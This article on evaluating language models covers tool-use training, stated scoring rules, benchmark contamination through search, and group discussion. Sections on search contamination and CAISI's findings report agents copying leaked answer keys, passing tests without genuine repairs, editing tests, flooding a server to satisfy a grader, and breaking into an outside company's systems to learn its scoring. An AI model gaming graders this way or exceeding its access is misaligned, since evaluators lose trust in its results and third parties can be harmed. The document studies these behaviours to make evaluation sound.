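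As a remedy, Yang and colleagues had another model, GPT-5 Nano, judge whether each call was necessary, and deducted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary one. Searches on mathematics problems fell to almost zero, with or without the cue, with little or no loss of accuracy. They reported results with this penalty only for mathematics, where the model never needs to search, so the results don't show whether it kept making useful searches on factual questions. All the experiments used artificial cues, one 7B model, 1,000 training questions and a single run of 30 training steps per condition. It is not known how often ordinary training data contain correlations this strong.

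### When training reduces tool use

Outcome-only training can also lead a model to use its tools less. Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, trained Mini-o3, a 7B vision model that can zoom in on parts of an image, to answer questions about the positions of objects in space. During training, its use of the zoom fell from about 20% of attempts to about 2%, while its accuracy rose to 59.2%. *MENTOR* (2025) likewise reports that small language models came to avoid tools when they received only an occasional reward for a correct outcome.

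*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) shows that, in a version of GRPO that handles several rounds of tool use, the net credit for tool calls is negative exactly when wrong attempts contain more tool-call tokens per round than correct ones. In the example with eight attempts, if one correct attempt and three wrong ones had called the calculator, the net credit for the calls would be −2 instead of +2. This can happen even with a useful tool, because models tend to try again after a call fails, and attempts that are going badly accumulate calls. In a Qwen2.5-3B model trained on mathematics, the net credit was negative in most batches. The model kept using its tool about as often, but fewer of its calls ran successfully, and its accuracy eventually fell below that of a reference model without tools.

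In that experiment, the number of calls in wrong attempts kept rising during training, while the number in correct attempts stayed about level. Zeng and colleagues found a rise in calls from 2.2 to 6.8, but they counted calls on AIME problems, most of which the 7B model still got wrong after training. Part of that increase may therefore have come from repeated attempts to fix a failing solution.

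### Bonuses and penalties for calls

Developers can reward a model for using its tools. Kim and colleagues added a bonus for correct answers that used the zoom at least once. Mini-o3 went from zooming in 20% of attempts to 100%, but its accuracy was only 59.9%, compared with 59.2% without the bonus. On a separate test of depth perception, it scored 74.5% with the bonus and 76.7% without it. They got their best result, 62.9%, by encouraging more varied attempts during training, and by the end that model zoomed in only about 3% of the time. A model barred from zooming throughout reached 58.1%. They conclude that tools help a model explore during training even if it later stops using them. Some of these differences are only about a point, though. In a trial on medical images with a wider range of tools, the three kinds of training ranked in the same order.

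A reward can encourage extra tool calls without explicitly rewarding them. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) describes a reward for making all the calls in a reference solution. Each additional call improves the odds of matching one of them, so the reward favours making many calls. The method therefore needs a second term that penalises calls beyond a budget. In *Feedback-Driven Tool-Use Improvements in Large Language Models via Automated Build Environments* (2025), a 7B model overused its tools when it was rewarded only for completing tasks. When the reward counted only the precision of its calls, the model left tasks unfinished.

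Penalties can remove many tool calls with little loss of accuracy. *AdaTIR* (2026) adjusts training to the difficulty of the question, and on GSM8K it lowered the average number of calls from 0.83 to 0.02 while accuracy rose by 1.8%. But a badly sized penalty can weaken the incentive to answer correctly. With the 0.5 deduction that Yang and colleagues used, a correct answer with two needless calls scores 0, the same as a wrong answer with none. If all the attempts in a group receive the same reward, GRPO gets no learning signal from them, which *CARE-PO* (2026) notes as a problem with efficiency rewards in general. It also cites the risk that models will cut useful calls along with needless ones.

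Feng and colleagues measure what each use of the tool changed, rather than penalizing every call. During training, the model answers just before it runs its code and again after it reads the result, and both answers are scored against the key. The code is rewarded if it turned a wrong answer right and penalized if it turned a right answer wrong. If the answer stayed right or stayed wrong, the code gets no share of the reward or penalty for the final answer, so a failed attempt on a hard question doesn't discourage the model from trying a tool.

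## Whether models consult when the score favours it

Training gives a model habits about when to ask for help, and an exam may state a scoring rule that calls for different behaviour. An ideal examinee would follow the rule regardless of its habits. In the most direct test of this, You and colleagues found that the language models they studied mostly did not follow the rule.

The experiment used seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from three developers. Each model received 2,291 questions from MMLU-Redux, an error-checked version of a general-knowledge test. The prompt listed four possible answers and a fifth choice, consulting an expert. It also stated the expert's accuracy (60%, 80% or 95%), a fixed penalty for consulting (0, 0.1 or 0.2 points) and a penalty for waiting (six levels from 0 to 1.5 points). These settings gave 54 combinations.

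To work out what each model should have done, the researchers estimated its chance of being right alone. They gave it a separate prompt containing only the question and its options, and recorded the probability it gave to its preferred option. They then used other questions to rescale these probabilities to match how often the model was right, which left an average error of about 2 to 6 percentage points. The prompt never mentioned an expert, so the estimate stayed the same when the terms of consulting changed. Comparing the estimate with the consultation threshold gives the best choice under each set of terms.

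At the highest waiting charge, answering alone is the right choice whatever that estimate is. Consulting the expert earns at most −0.5 (1 point for a correct answer minus the charge of 1.5), which is less than a wrong answer given alone earns.

### How the models responded to accuracy and cost

The table compares the seven models' behaviour with the choices that would have maximised their expected scores.

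| Terms of consulting | Best policy | What the seven models did |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's accuracy rises from 60% to 95%, no charges | Consult more often, by 42.0 to 72.4 percentage points | Between 4.3 points less often and 5.6 points more often |
| Waiting charge rises from 0 to 0.1 | Consult less often, by 10.1 to 15.6 points | Between 0.6 points less often and 14.4 points more often |
| Waiting charge of 0.8 | Never consult | Consulted in 20.3% to 96.2% of cases |
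| Waiting charge of 1.5 | Never consult | Consulted in 20.8% to 94.1% of cases |

The expert's accuracy barely affected how often the seven models consulted. Four of them consulted at least 12 percentage points more often once there was a small penalty for waiting. As the penalty rose further, only Gemma-4-E4B consulted noticeably less, falling from 62% of cases at 0.1 to 56% at 1.5. Six models consulted more often at the highest penalty than with none.

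The models consulted more when they were less sure. With no waiting charge, they asked on 38.3% to 97.9% of the questions in their least confident tenth and on 0% to 52% in their most confident tenth. Some of this pattern may come from how You and colleagues identified a model's choice. They counted a model as consulting if the digit for the expert was more probable than any single answer digit. An unsure model spreads its probability over several answers, so the expert's digit can be the most probable even when the model is no more inclined to ask. High confidence also did little to stop models from consulting when the charge made it a poor choice. At a charge of 0.1, Qwen3-32B consulted on 83.9% of the questions in its most confident tenth, although the best policy for any of the seven models was to consult on at most 4.9%.

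The study is a preprint, and its design limits how far the rates apply elsewhere. You et al. switched off the models' reasoning mode, so each model had to choose without first working through the scores. They also excluded models that consulted less than 5% or more than 95% of the time when the expert was right 80% of the time and consulting carried no penalty. Because the expert's answer replaced the model's own, the rates may not hold for advice that a model can ignore.

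A wider run covered 46 models from nine developers, including proprietary ones such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. With an 80% expert and a charge of 1.5, 28 models consulted on clearly more than 5% of questions, including 16 that did so on clearly more than half. The other 18 either seldom consulted or answered too few questions to tell, since some models were given only 100 at each charge. So accepting a guaranteed loss is common but not universal. Comparisons between models are rough because they gave their choices in different formats.

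### Wording that leaves the points unchanged

Models receive a scoring rule as text, and changing that text can affect their choices even when the points stay the same. In one variation with no deductions, You and colleagues added that the expert would reply after 0 seconds. Five of the seven models then consulted more often, by 0.7 to 23.0 percentage points. Extending the wait to 10 seconds reduced consulting by 8.1 percentage points in Qwen3-32B but had little effect on most of the others. In a separate test on science questions, raising the expert's accuracy and the deduction for consulting by the same amount made Qwen3-4B consult 7.6 percentage points more often, although the expected score from consulting hadn't changed.

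Praise can act as an incentive too. Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, gave OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B the same calculation problems under two kinds of prompt, with no tools. One praised caution and encouraged the model to hedge if it was unsure, while the other praised confident, concise answers. With reasoning set to high, the model got 19 of 24 answers right under the first prompt and 16 under the second. With reasoning set to medium, it got 15 right under both. A difference of three answers is too small to show that praising caution improves accuracy.

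The errors changed more than the accuracy did. Ahmed and colleagues counted eight confident wrong answers when the prompt praised confidence and four when it praised caution. The cautious prompt also produced more hedging and about 550 more characters of hidden reasoning. These are small counts from one model, but they suggest that an examiner who penalises confident errors could change a score by changing the tone of the instructions. The model had no outside help available, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same praise would make a model consult more.

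### Penalties for wrong answers

Exams that let a model say "I don't know" test the same premise without an expert. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash that a wrong answer would lose them between 0.1 and 100 points. A correct answer earned 1 point and abstaining earned 0. At the top penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. Yet the models abstained about as often at every penalty, and telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

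The same experiment asked the models how confident they were. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the models made the choice their stated confidence called for only 11.9% to 61.9% of the time when the penalty was 10 or more. A version of DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning switched on had the lowest rate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that stated confidence may be a poor guide to a model's internal confidence, but the result suggests that reasoning alone wouldn't fix the behaviour seen in the consultation experiment.

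An earlier study, *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025), included a rule under which answering could never raise a model's score. Correct answers and refusals both earned 0, and wrong answers lost a point. Models from 2024 refused only 6% to 42% of a set of graduate-level science questions. A model that was certain of its answer would lose nothing by giving it, but scores elsewhere in the study imply that the six models tested got only about 37% to 57% of these questions right. They also refused some questions under rules that made even a random guess worthwhile, so they weren't simply too eager to answer.

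Other models do respond to a stated threshold. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B abstained more often as the confidence threshold in its prompt rose. But its own confidence had too little effect: a one-point rise in confidence offset only a 0.66-point rise in the threshold. The four leading models that scored below zero in the case study by Kalai and colleagues also abstained more at higher thresholds.

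*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gave 11 frontier models penalties of up to 100 points, offered them "I don't know" for 0 points, and told them to maximise their expected reward. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, which reviews this work, the penalties changed abstention only partly.

The small open models tested in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* did worse. Without the added line that made them abstain on almost everything, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 5.5 percentage points. On average, a model declined 13.5% of questions at one threshold but answered them at a stricter one, which no fixed estimate of its chance of being right could justify. A threshold of 0.75 written as point penalties produced 24% abstention, while a line that permitted abstaining but gave no threshold produced 55%.

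### Bad calculation or learned habit?

These results may mean that models respond to incentives but calculate badly. You et al. tested the calculation alone by giving their seven models only the model's supposed accuracy, the expert's accuracy and a charge, with no question to answer. The models could pick the larger of two numbers almost every time, but they chose the higher-scoring action only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time. Always choosing the same action would have been correct 50% of the time. When the prompt supplied both expected scores, the models chose correctly 83.4% to 99.7% of the time.

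Wu and colleagues found a similar gap when they turned their exam into a plain bet on one of four boxes. Under the rule where answering could never gain anything, models now refused 93% to 99% of the time. They then split the original exam into three separate requests, asking the model to answer, estimate its confidence, and decide whether the answer was worth giving. With a penalty of 8 on the science questions, GPT-4o's score rose from −3.21 to −0.05, and the score of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, rose from −1.41 to −0.23. Listing the same steps in a single prompt didn't reliably help.

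These gains support the idea that models can weigh a bet but often fail to do so while also answering a question. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 still scored below zero, the score they would have earned by refusing every question. The three-step method also tended to lower scores when guessing was worthwhile, because models refused too often. Some of the improvement under high penalties may therefore come from models refusing more in general.

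Bad arithmetic doesn't explain why models consult more when there is a charge for it. In another variation, You and colleagues put the expected score from consulting in the prompt, and all seven models still consulted more when the first small charge was added. With an expert who is right 80% of the time and a charge of 1.5, that expected score is −0.7, while answering alone can't score below zero. Yet only Qwen3-14B consulted less as the charge rose towards 1.5. The other models changed little or consulted more.

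The other reading is that models follow learned habits that the stated score barely affects, so words in the prompt can trigger a response even when the points make it a bad choice. Experiments on internal activations offer some support. You et al. took a prompt with a small charge for help and copied the model's internal state at the charge into a prompt where help was free. In Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, this moved the choice towards consulting, as the charge itself had done. Those models therefore registered the charge but reacted to it in the wrong direction. Perhaps any extra detail about the expert makes consulting more prominent, which would also fit the effect of a 0-second wait, but these experiments don't establish that.

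*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* includes a test in which models don't have to judge their own accuracy. The prompt gave a model a candidate answer, the probability that it was correct, and the threshold for giving it. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 versions of small models averaged 0.037 with the question in the prompt and 0.182 with only the numbers. Qwen3-14B, a larger model, reached 0.46 with the question included, but in the ordinary exam its abstention rate rose by only 3.4 points when the threshold went from 0.5 to 0.9.

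For small open models answering without extended reasoning, habit seems a better explanation than poor calculation, because they often behave the same way even when given the calculation. Larger models partly adjust to thresholds, and poor calculation remains a plausible explanation for them. Both causes can operate in one model, which may compare two expected scores correctly when that is its only task but fall back on a familiar response when it also has to answer an exam question.

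### Training models to follow the score

Training can change a habit. To make models consult when that had the higher expected score, You and colleagues tried three training methods on three of their models. They measured regret, the expected points lost by choosing the worse option. On new questions with charges in the range used for training, average regret fell by 59% to 87%, from 0.100–0.129 points per question to 0.016–0.041.

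The trained models also became less consistent. The researchers presented the same question under three combinations of accuracy and charges that gave the same expected score from consulting. A model's choices differed within 5% to 10% of these groups of three before training and within 11% to 31% afterwards. The trained models therefore still reacted to how an expected score was made up as well as to its size. The original models didn't necessarily understand the rule better, since a model can be consistent by ignoring the terms. At waiting charges above the training range, regret fell in two models but rose in SmolLM3-3B.

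*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reports a similar problem with training a model to abstain. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the easier threshold of 0.3, which it hadn't seen. At 0.75 it answered about 1%, but more than 93% when it was also asked to keep the reply to a few words. Training on four thresholds made the model respond to the threshold in a more orderly way, but the same request still made it answer nearly everything.

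### Letting an outside rule choose

Another option is to let an outside rule choose instead of the model. You and colleagues tested this with eight models on 2,000 trivia questions. The expert was a language model, Qwen3-32B, which was right about 64% of the time. They stored each model's own answer and the expert's answer to every question. The rule then compared the model's measured confidence with the expert's accuracy, adjusted for the charges, and picked one of the two answers. It earned 0.180 to 0.273 more points per question than the model's own choices. Since the available answers were the same, the whole gain came from choosing between them better.

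The rule worked nearly as well without information about which questions were difficult. When it used a single average accuracy for each model instead of confidence on each question, the gain was 0.185 to 0.276 points. The choice of charges helps explain this. The test covered 18 conditions, some of which put the charge on answering alone, and in at least seven of the 18 the same choice was right for every question. For example, a charge of 0.8 for consulting exceeds the expected score of an expert with 64% accuracy. Charges closer to the value of the help would leave less room for improvement by a rule that ignores differences between questions.

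Keeping the calculation outside the model also avoids disturbing its answers. When You and colleagues put the expected scores into the exam prompt for three models, the loss of accuracy described earlier cancelled most or all of the benefit. In one setting, the changes in the models' overall scores ranged from −0.265 to +0.026 points per question, and in a second setting all three scored lower.

An outside rule still depends on the confidence a model states. When Wang and colleagues applied one to their models' answers on Humanity's Last Exam, every model's score improved at high penalties but stayed below zero, so abstaining on every question would have scored better. GPT-4.1-mini, for instance, stated an average confidence of about 91%, with an average gap of 84 points between its confidence and its accuracy.

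Even corrected confidence may not be reliable on another exam. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reports that a rule adjusted on one set of trivia questions scored worse than abstaining throughout when it was applied, at a threshold of 0.75, to another set that included more obscure facts. A designer therefore needs labelled questions similar to those in the exam. An outside rule is unsuitable if the exam is meant to measure whether a model knows when to ask, because the harness makes that decision.

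## When outside help makes a score misleading

A model's score can be misleading even if the model asks for help exactly when the scoring rule favours asking. The model might work out an answer from a textbook page, or it might copy the answer from a website that prints the exam question with its key. A grader that checks only the final answer gives the same points in both cases.

### One search, four cases

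If a model answering the posture question searches the web for "baroreceptor response standing to supine", that search can fall under any of four cases.

| Case | Circumstances | What a correct answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Help the exam intends | The examiner wants to know how well the model answers medical questions with a search engine. The model finds a physiology text and applies it. | The model can answer such questions with search |
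| Permitted help that bypasses the construct | The examiner wants to test reasoning, but allows search so that the model can look up unfamiliar terms. A page spells out what happens to all three quantities. | The model can find and read a conclusion |
| An answer key met by accident | The examiner allows search, and one of the results is a flashcard site with this very question and its answer. | Very little, since the model may have copied |
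| Help taken against the rules | The instructions forbid searching, but the harness has left a connection open and the model uses it. | Nothing reliable about what the model knows unaided |

The rows all have the same query but differ in the examiner's purpose, the page that comes back and the rules of the exam, so nobody can classify a search from the query alone.

The same thing happens in coding tests. In SWE-bench, a model gets a real bug report from an open-source project and must repair the code, which the project's developers have already done. Some reports link to web pages with useful details, but web access can also lead the model to the published repair. The experiments in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) therefore ran without web access, which also withheld some useful context. Their rules also banned two commands that display a project's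 history. A model that looks up the later repair in the history is therefore breaking a rule, but without the ban it would be using permitted help that bypasses the skill the test is meant to measure.

Bypasses of this kind can account for a large part of a score. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that in 2024 Aleithan and colleagues examined one agent's apparent successes on SWE-bench and found that 32.67% of them had a solution leaked in material the agent was free to read. If the benchmark is meant to measure whether a model can infer a repair from an ordinary bug report, those tasks measured something easier. The figure covers one agent running one model, so it isn't an estimate for others.

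Agents can find answers without searching the web. CAISI found that agents taking Cybench, a set of hacking exercises in which the answer is a secret string, had discovered one of the strings in a configuration file where someone had left it by mistake. Agents can also break rules outside the exam. METR, a group that tests AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into an outside company's systems in July 2026, apparently to learn how the scoring worked.

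Whether a model meant to cheat doesn't affect the validity of its score. NIST counts any solution that violates the evaluator's intent as cheating, even if the prompt stated no rule and the model couldn't have known of one. Whether the model broke a stated rule matters for a separate claim about how well it follows instructions. Loopholes also make comparisons unfair, because a model that sticks to the intended task can score lower than one that exploits them.

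It is often hard to tell whether a model found an answer key by accident or on purpose. A model that pastes a whole question into a search engine will find the key if someone has posted it, and the query doesn't show whether the model was looking for one. If a model clearly searches for the key and no rule forbids it, the search counts as permitted help that bypasses the construct.

### Exam questions on Hugging Face

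*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) named the problem of answer keys appearing in search results. Search-time contamination occurs when a search during the exam returns clues to an answer that come from the exam's own question set. This differs from seeing the questions in training, because a model that finished training before the exam existed can still find the questions online.

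Han and colleagues tested three search agents from Perplexity, a company that sells AI search, on Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They then checked the agents' sources for copies of the benchmarks on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share models and datasets. They found copies for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, about 1% of those in SimpleQA, and between 1.9% and 4.2% of attempts at GPQA questions, which they summarise as roughly 3%. In one transcript, an agent compared its own wrong answer with the one in a copy that a third party had uploaded, and submitted the copy's answer.

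On Humanity's Last Exam, one agent was over 10 percentage points more accurate on questions with a copy on Hugging Face than on the others, and another was 20 points more accurate. Because the copied questions might have been easier, Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy on them fell by about 15%. NIST's summary of the study omits that this drop applies only to those questions.

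The effect on total scores was modest. If accuracy falls by 15 percentage points on 3.4% of questions, the total score falls by about half a point. Han and colleagues argue that small differences can still decide rankings on a hard exam, and mention that OpenAI's o3 leads its o4-mini by only 2.2%. A half-point change wouldn't reverse that order, but it could change the ranking of models with closer scores.

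The check looked only at web addresses. For Humanity's Last Exam, it counted any Hugging Face page whose address contained the letters "hle", so it missed copies on other sites and could have counted an unrelated dataset about athletes, since "athletes" contains those letters. The rates also depend on the search tool. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, perhaps because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

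In another run, Han and colleagues limited the agents to pages dated before each benchmark's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were lower than with ordinary search but still well above those with no search. Most of what search added was therefore available before the exams existed. The rest may have come from later copies and discussions of the questions, but the date filter was imperfect and would also have removed legitimate new pages.

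### Three kinds of leak in medical exams

A suspicious web address doesn't prove that an agent saw an answer. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates three kinds of leak. In a metadata leak, a search returns the address of a page associated with the benchmark or with exam questions in general. In a question leak, the agent opens a page that has the question's wording or its source passage but not the answer. In an answer leak, the page also has the answer.

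They ran Tongyi Deep Research, an openly available search agent, on six sets of medical and scientific questions. The table counts each question once, under its most serious leak. HLE-149 is a checked set of biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

| Benchmark | No leak | Metadata only | Question, no answer | Answer | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, no leak | Accuracy, answer leaked |
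|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 872 | 351 | 16 | 34 | 91.3% | 92.8% | 97.1% |
| MMLU (medical) | 382 | 114 | 6 | 42 | 94.9% | 94.2% | 97.6% |
| MedMCQA | 533 | 934 | 115 | 507 | 87.3% | 90.2% | 94.9% |
| MedXpertQA | 1,456 | 971 | 0 | 23 | 40.6% | 37.6% | 73.9% |
| HLE-149 | 77 | 66 | 3 | 3 | 24.8% | 20.8% | 100% |
| Medbullets | 203 | 81 | 5 | 9 | 76.2% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams that many websites reprint. In MedXpertQA and HLE-149, both from 2025, metadata leaks were common but answers seldom leaked. The metadata counts are probably too high, because the list of suspicious addresses includes all of GitHub and words such as "quiz", "question" and "test", so an ordinary medical search could easily return a match.

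Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination can inflate performance by up to 4%, with the maximum on questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They don't show the calculation, but the number matches the gap between the agent's accuracy on all of HLE-149 (24.8%) and on the 77 questions without a leak (20.8%). Only three of the 149 questions had a leaked answer, so leaked answers added at most two percentage points, even if the agent would have got all three wrong without them.

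The comparison also rests on Wang and colleagues' stated assumption that questions with and without leaks are about equally difficult. There is good reason to doubt this, because an agent is likely to search longer on a hard question, and every extra search is another chance to hit a benchmark page. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the same subtraction gives −1.5 and −2.9 points, which would mean that leaks made the agent worse. More plausibly, the leaks turned up on harder questions. Han and colleagues' agents likewise did no better on GPQA questions with a copy on Hugging Face than on the others, yet blocking the site lowered one agent's accuracy on the questions with copies.

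Comparisons within a single attempt avoid part of this difficulty. Wang and colleagues compared the agent's answer before and after it opened a page with the answer key. The share of correct answers rose from 19% to 79% on MedMCQA and from 8% to 90% on MedQA. These figures somewhat exaggerate the rise, because they counted an agent that hadn't yet answered as wrong, but a rise this large is hard to explain without copying. Question leaks had no consistent effect on final accuracy.

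A leaked answer adds nothing to a score if the model would have been right anyway. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without. The share of questions with leaked answers is therefore a poor guide to how much leaks inflate a score.

Some apparent leaks may even be help that test-takers are meant to have. Valyu, an agent that draws on curated sources, opened no leaked answers on those 100 questions, but it opened them on 65 or 78 of 100 questions from PubMedQA (the paper gives both figures). PubMedQA's questions come from research abstracts that Valyu can search, and each question is normally supplied with its abstract. An agent that finds the abstract has therefore only recovered material that would usually come with the question.

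The cleanest comparison gives an agent the same questions with and without access to the leaks. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) did this with five open-weight search agents on BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts online. It found leaks in 2.1% to 11.2% of attempts. With the leaks blocked, overall accuracy fell by 0.1 to 5.1 percentage points. Agents-A1 lost the most, falling from 63.4% to 58.3% overall. Its accuracy on the affected questions fell from 91.6% to 46.5%, so it could still answer almost half of them without the leak.

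That loss moved Agents-A1 from just above Pang and colleagues' own model, which scored 61.6%, to below it. They have an interest in that result and report no leak rate for their model. Still, the comparison suggests that contamination can be negligible for one agent and large enough to change another's ranking on the same exam.

### What CAISI found in its own evaluations

Published studies of contamination often pick benchmarks or agents where leaks are likely. CAISI instead searched transcripts it had already collected for other purposes. A language model flagged suspicious attempts, and people confirmed the successful ones. CAISI looked for outside information that gave the solution away and for what it calls grader gaming, in which a model passes the automatic check without doing the task.

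| Behaviour | Benchmark | Confirmed successes |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a published walkthrough or answer string online | Cybench, 40 tasks | GPT-5: 3; o3: 1 |
| Looking up a newer version of the code with the bug already repaired | SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | o3: 2 |
| Passing the tests without a genuine repair | SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | o4-mini: 5 |

Both code lookups used permitted access. The agents had an internet connection so they could install the software a task required, and o3 used it to read how other people had fixed the bug. Claude Opus 4 also looked at later changes in a project's history, but CAISI found no case where it saw the repair for its own task. On CVE-Bench, where a model must exploit a known security flaw in a server, several models produced the required effect without using that flaw. GPT-4o, for instance, took a server offline by flooding it with data.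 This grader gaming needs no outside help, but it makes the score misleading in the same way.

Successful cases were too rare to matter for most comparisons, at two code lookups in 498 tasks (0.4%). Failed efforts were much more common. All 14 models in one analysis tried at least once to guess a Cybench answer string from clues in the task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess succeeded. Models also edited the tests for their own code on SWE-bench Verified, which did not raise their scores because the grader restores the original tests before marking the work.

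CAISI warns that its tool may have missed cases, and the number of attempts per task varied between models. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at finding such shortcuts. The only two models that successfully looked up Cybench answers, o3 and GPT-5, were among the more capable. NIST also cites an experiment with deliberately impossible tasks, in which some leading models cheated in most cases and more capable models generally cheated more.

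How often a model uses a leak can also depend on the prompt. The public version of SWE-Bench-Pro, a harder coding benchmark, gave agents access to later changes to each project. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that some models scored about the same whether or not that history was available. But when the prompt told agents to inspect the history, Qwen3.6 27B scored 17.13% higher than on a version with the history removed, and Qwen3-Coder Next scored 21.12% higher. A low count of successful lookups may therefore show only that the models weren't trying to use the leak.

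### When a search exam rewards memory

An exam meant to test search can make the opposite error and credit a model for finding what it already remembered. BrowseComp's questions were hard for the models of early 2025 to answer from memory. Pang and colleagues report that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, answers up to 28% of them without searching. When it is allowed to search, it may do little more on those questions than confirm a guess.

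In *LiveBrowseComp*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in several recent models. Without any tools, one model correctly answered 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions they used in at least one of four attempts. They also traced the models' search queries and found that more than half contained key information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in anything it had retrieved.

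They then let six models search a fixed collection after removing every document that supported the right answer. On average, the models solved 6.2% of questions in four attempts, compared with 26.1% without tools. An ideal examinee would have ignored the useless results and scored as well as it did without tools. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models rely on search to confirm their guesses and go wrong when it doesn't. Part of the drop may come from the instructions, though, because the prompt without tools told models to make their best educated guess, while the default search prompt told them to avoid unsupported speculation.

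To measure search with less help from memory, Fan and colleagues wrote LiveBrowseComp, a set of 335 questions that each depend on at least one fact published in the previous 90 days. They drew events from six regularly updated databases covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes. They dropped widely reported events, which models might pick up quickly, and facts that could soon change, such as box-office totals. Human writers then turned the remaining events into puzzles with several clues. The team discarded any puzzle that at least one of three other people solved within 30 minutes. Reviewers also removed questions answerable from older web pages.

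Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, the 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The table gives the scores of five models, averaged over four attempts.

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
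| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |

The paper's abstract gives the fall in scores as 25 to 40 points, but the falls in its results range from 13.8 to 35.8. The models' ranking also changed. DeepSeek v3.2 came last of the 11 on BrowseComp but sixth on LiveBrowseComp, which would fit with other models' BrowseComp scores having depended more on what they remembered.

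The new questions might simply be harder. To check, Fan and colleagues had a separate group of people attempt questions from both sets, spending at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, in similar amounts of time. This is good evidence that the sets are about equally hard for people, but models may struggle with different things. For example, all the models used the same search service, which may cover recent, obscure pages less well than older ones.

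Leaked answers could also explain some of the fall, since BrowseComp has been public since 2025 and the new questions had had little time to spread. Pang and colleagues' results suggest this effect is fairly small. Blocking leaks lowered their agents' BrowseComp scores by at most 5.1 points, much less than the falls in the table, although they tested mostly different agents.

A BrowseComp score that includes remembered answers is misleading only if someone uses it to claim that the model can find things it doesn't already know, such as last week's events or a company's private records. LiveBrowseComp is better evidence for that claim while its facts are new. But Fan and colleagues have published it on Hugging Face, so later models may learn its facts in training and search agents may find the questions there.

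## What a score means when the model may discuss its answer

A discussion partner gives the model an answer, often with reasons, whereas a search engine gives it pages to read. When an exam allows discussion, a model's score therefore depends on what its partners know and how readily it adopts their answers.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Each model first answers the question alone. The harness then sends every model the question again with the other models' answers, and each model keeps or revises its own. After a set number of rounds, the harness takes a majority vote over the latest answers. By contrast, the five copies of GPT-4 that discussed the posture question continued until they all agreed.

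### Scoring each model or the whole group

Suppose the examiner scores each model only on the answer it gives after the discussion. On right-or-wrong questions, two models that are right 70% and 50% of the time by themselves should both follow a partner who is right 90% of the time, like the free adviser in the earlier example. Both then score 90%, so the exam measures their partner and no longer separates the two models. If reasoning carries any penalty, an ideal examinee also has no reason to work on its first answer, because that answer earns no points.

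A group score creates a different problem, because it can lead a model to guess when it would have worked if scored alone. Suppose three models answer by majority vote and each receives the group's score. Working on a question deducts 0.10 points from a model's score but raises its accuracy from 50% to 70%. A model scored alone should work, since it gains 0.20 points before the deduction. In a group whose other two members are each right 70% of the time (independently), its vote matters only when they disagree, which happens on 42% of questions. Working then raises its score by only 0.42 × 0.20 = 0.084, less than the deduction, so the ideal examinee guesses. The group as a whole loses, because working would have raised all three members' scores by 0.084, a total of 0.252. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) calls this free-riding and attributes it to the same asymmetry,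 in which a member bears the whole burden of its effort but receives only a share of the benefit.

In an ordinary exam, reasoning has no downside for a model unless the scoring rule or its training penalises length. Models follow stated scores poorly when they are charged for one expert answer, so real groups may not behave as these calculations imply.

### What three votes are worth

A majority vote among several examinees can be more accurate than one examinee's answer, even without discussion. Take three examinees who are each right 70% of the time on right-or-wrong questions and whose errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so their majority is right 78.4% of the time. If they discuss the questions and score 77%, they do 7 points better than a single examinee but slightly worse than if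 they had voted without discussion. Only a score above 78.4% could be credited to the discussion.

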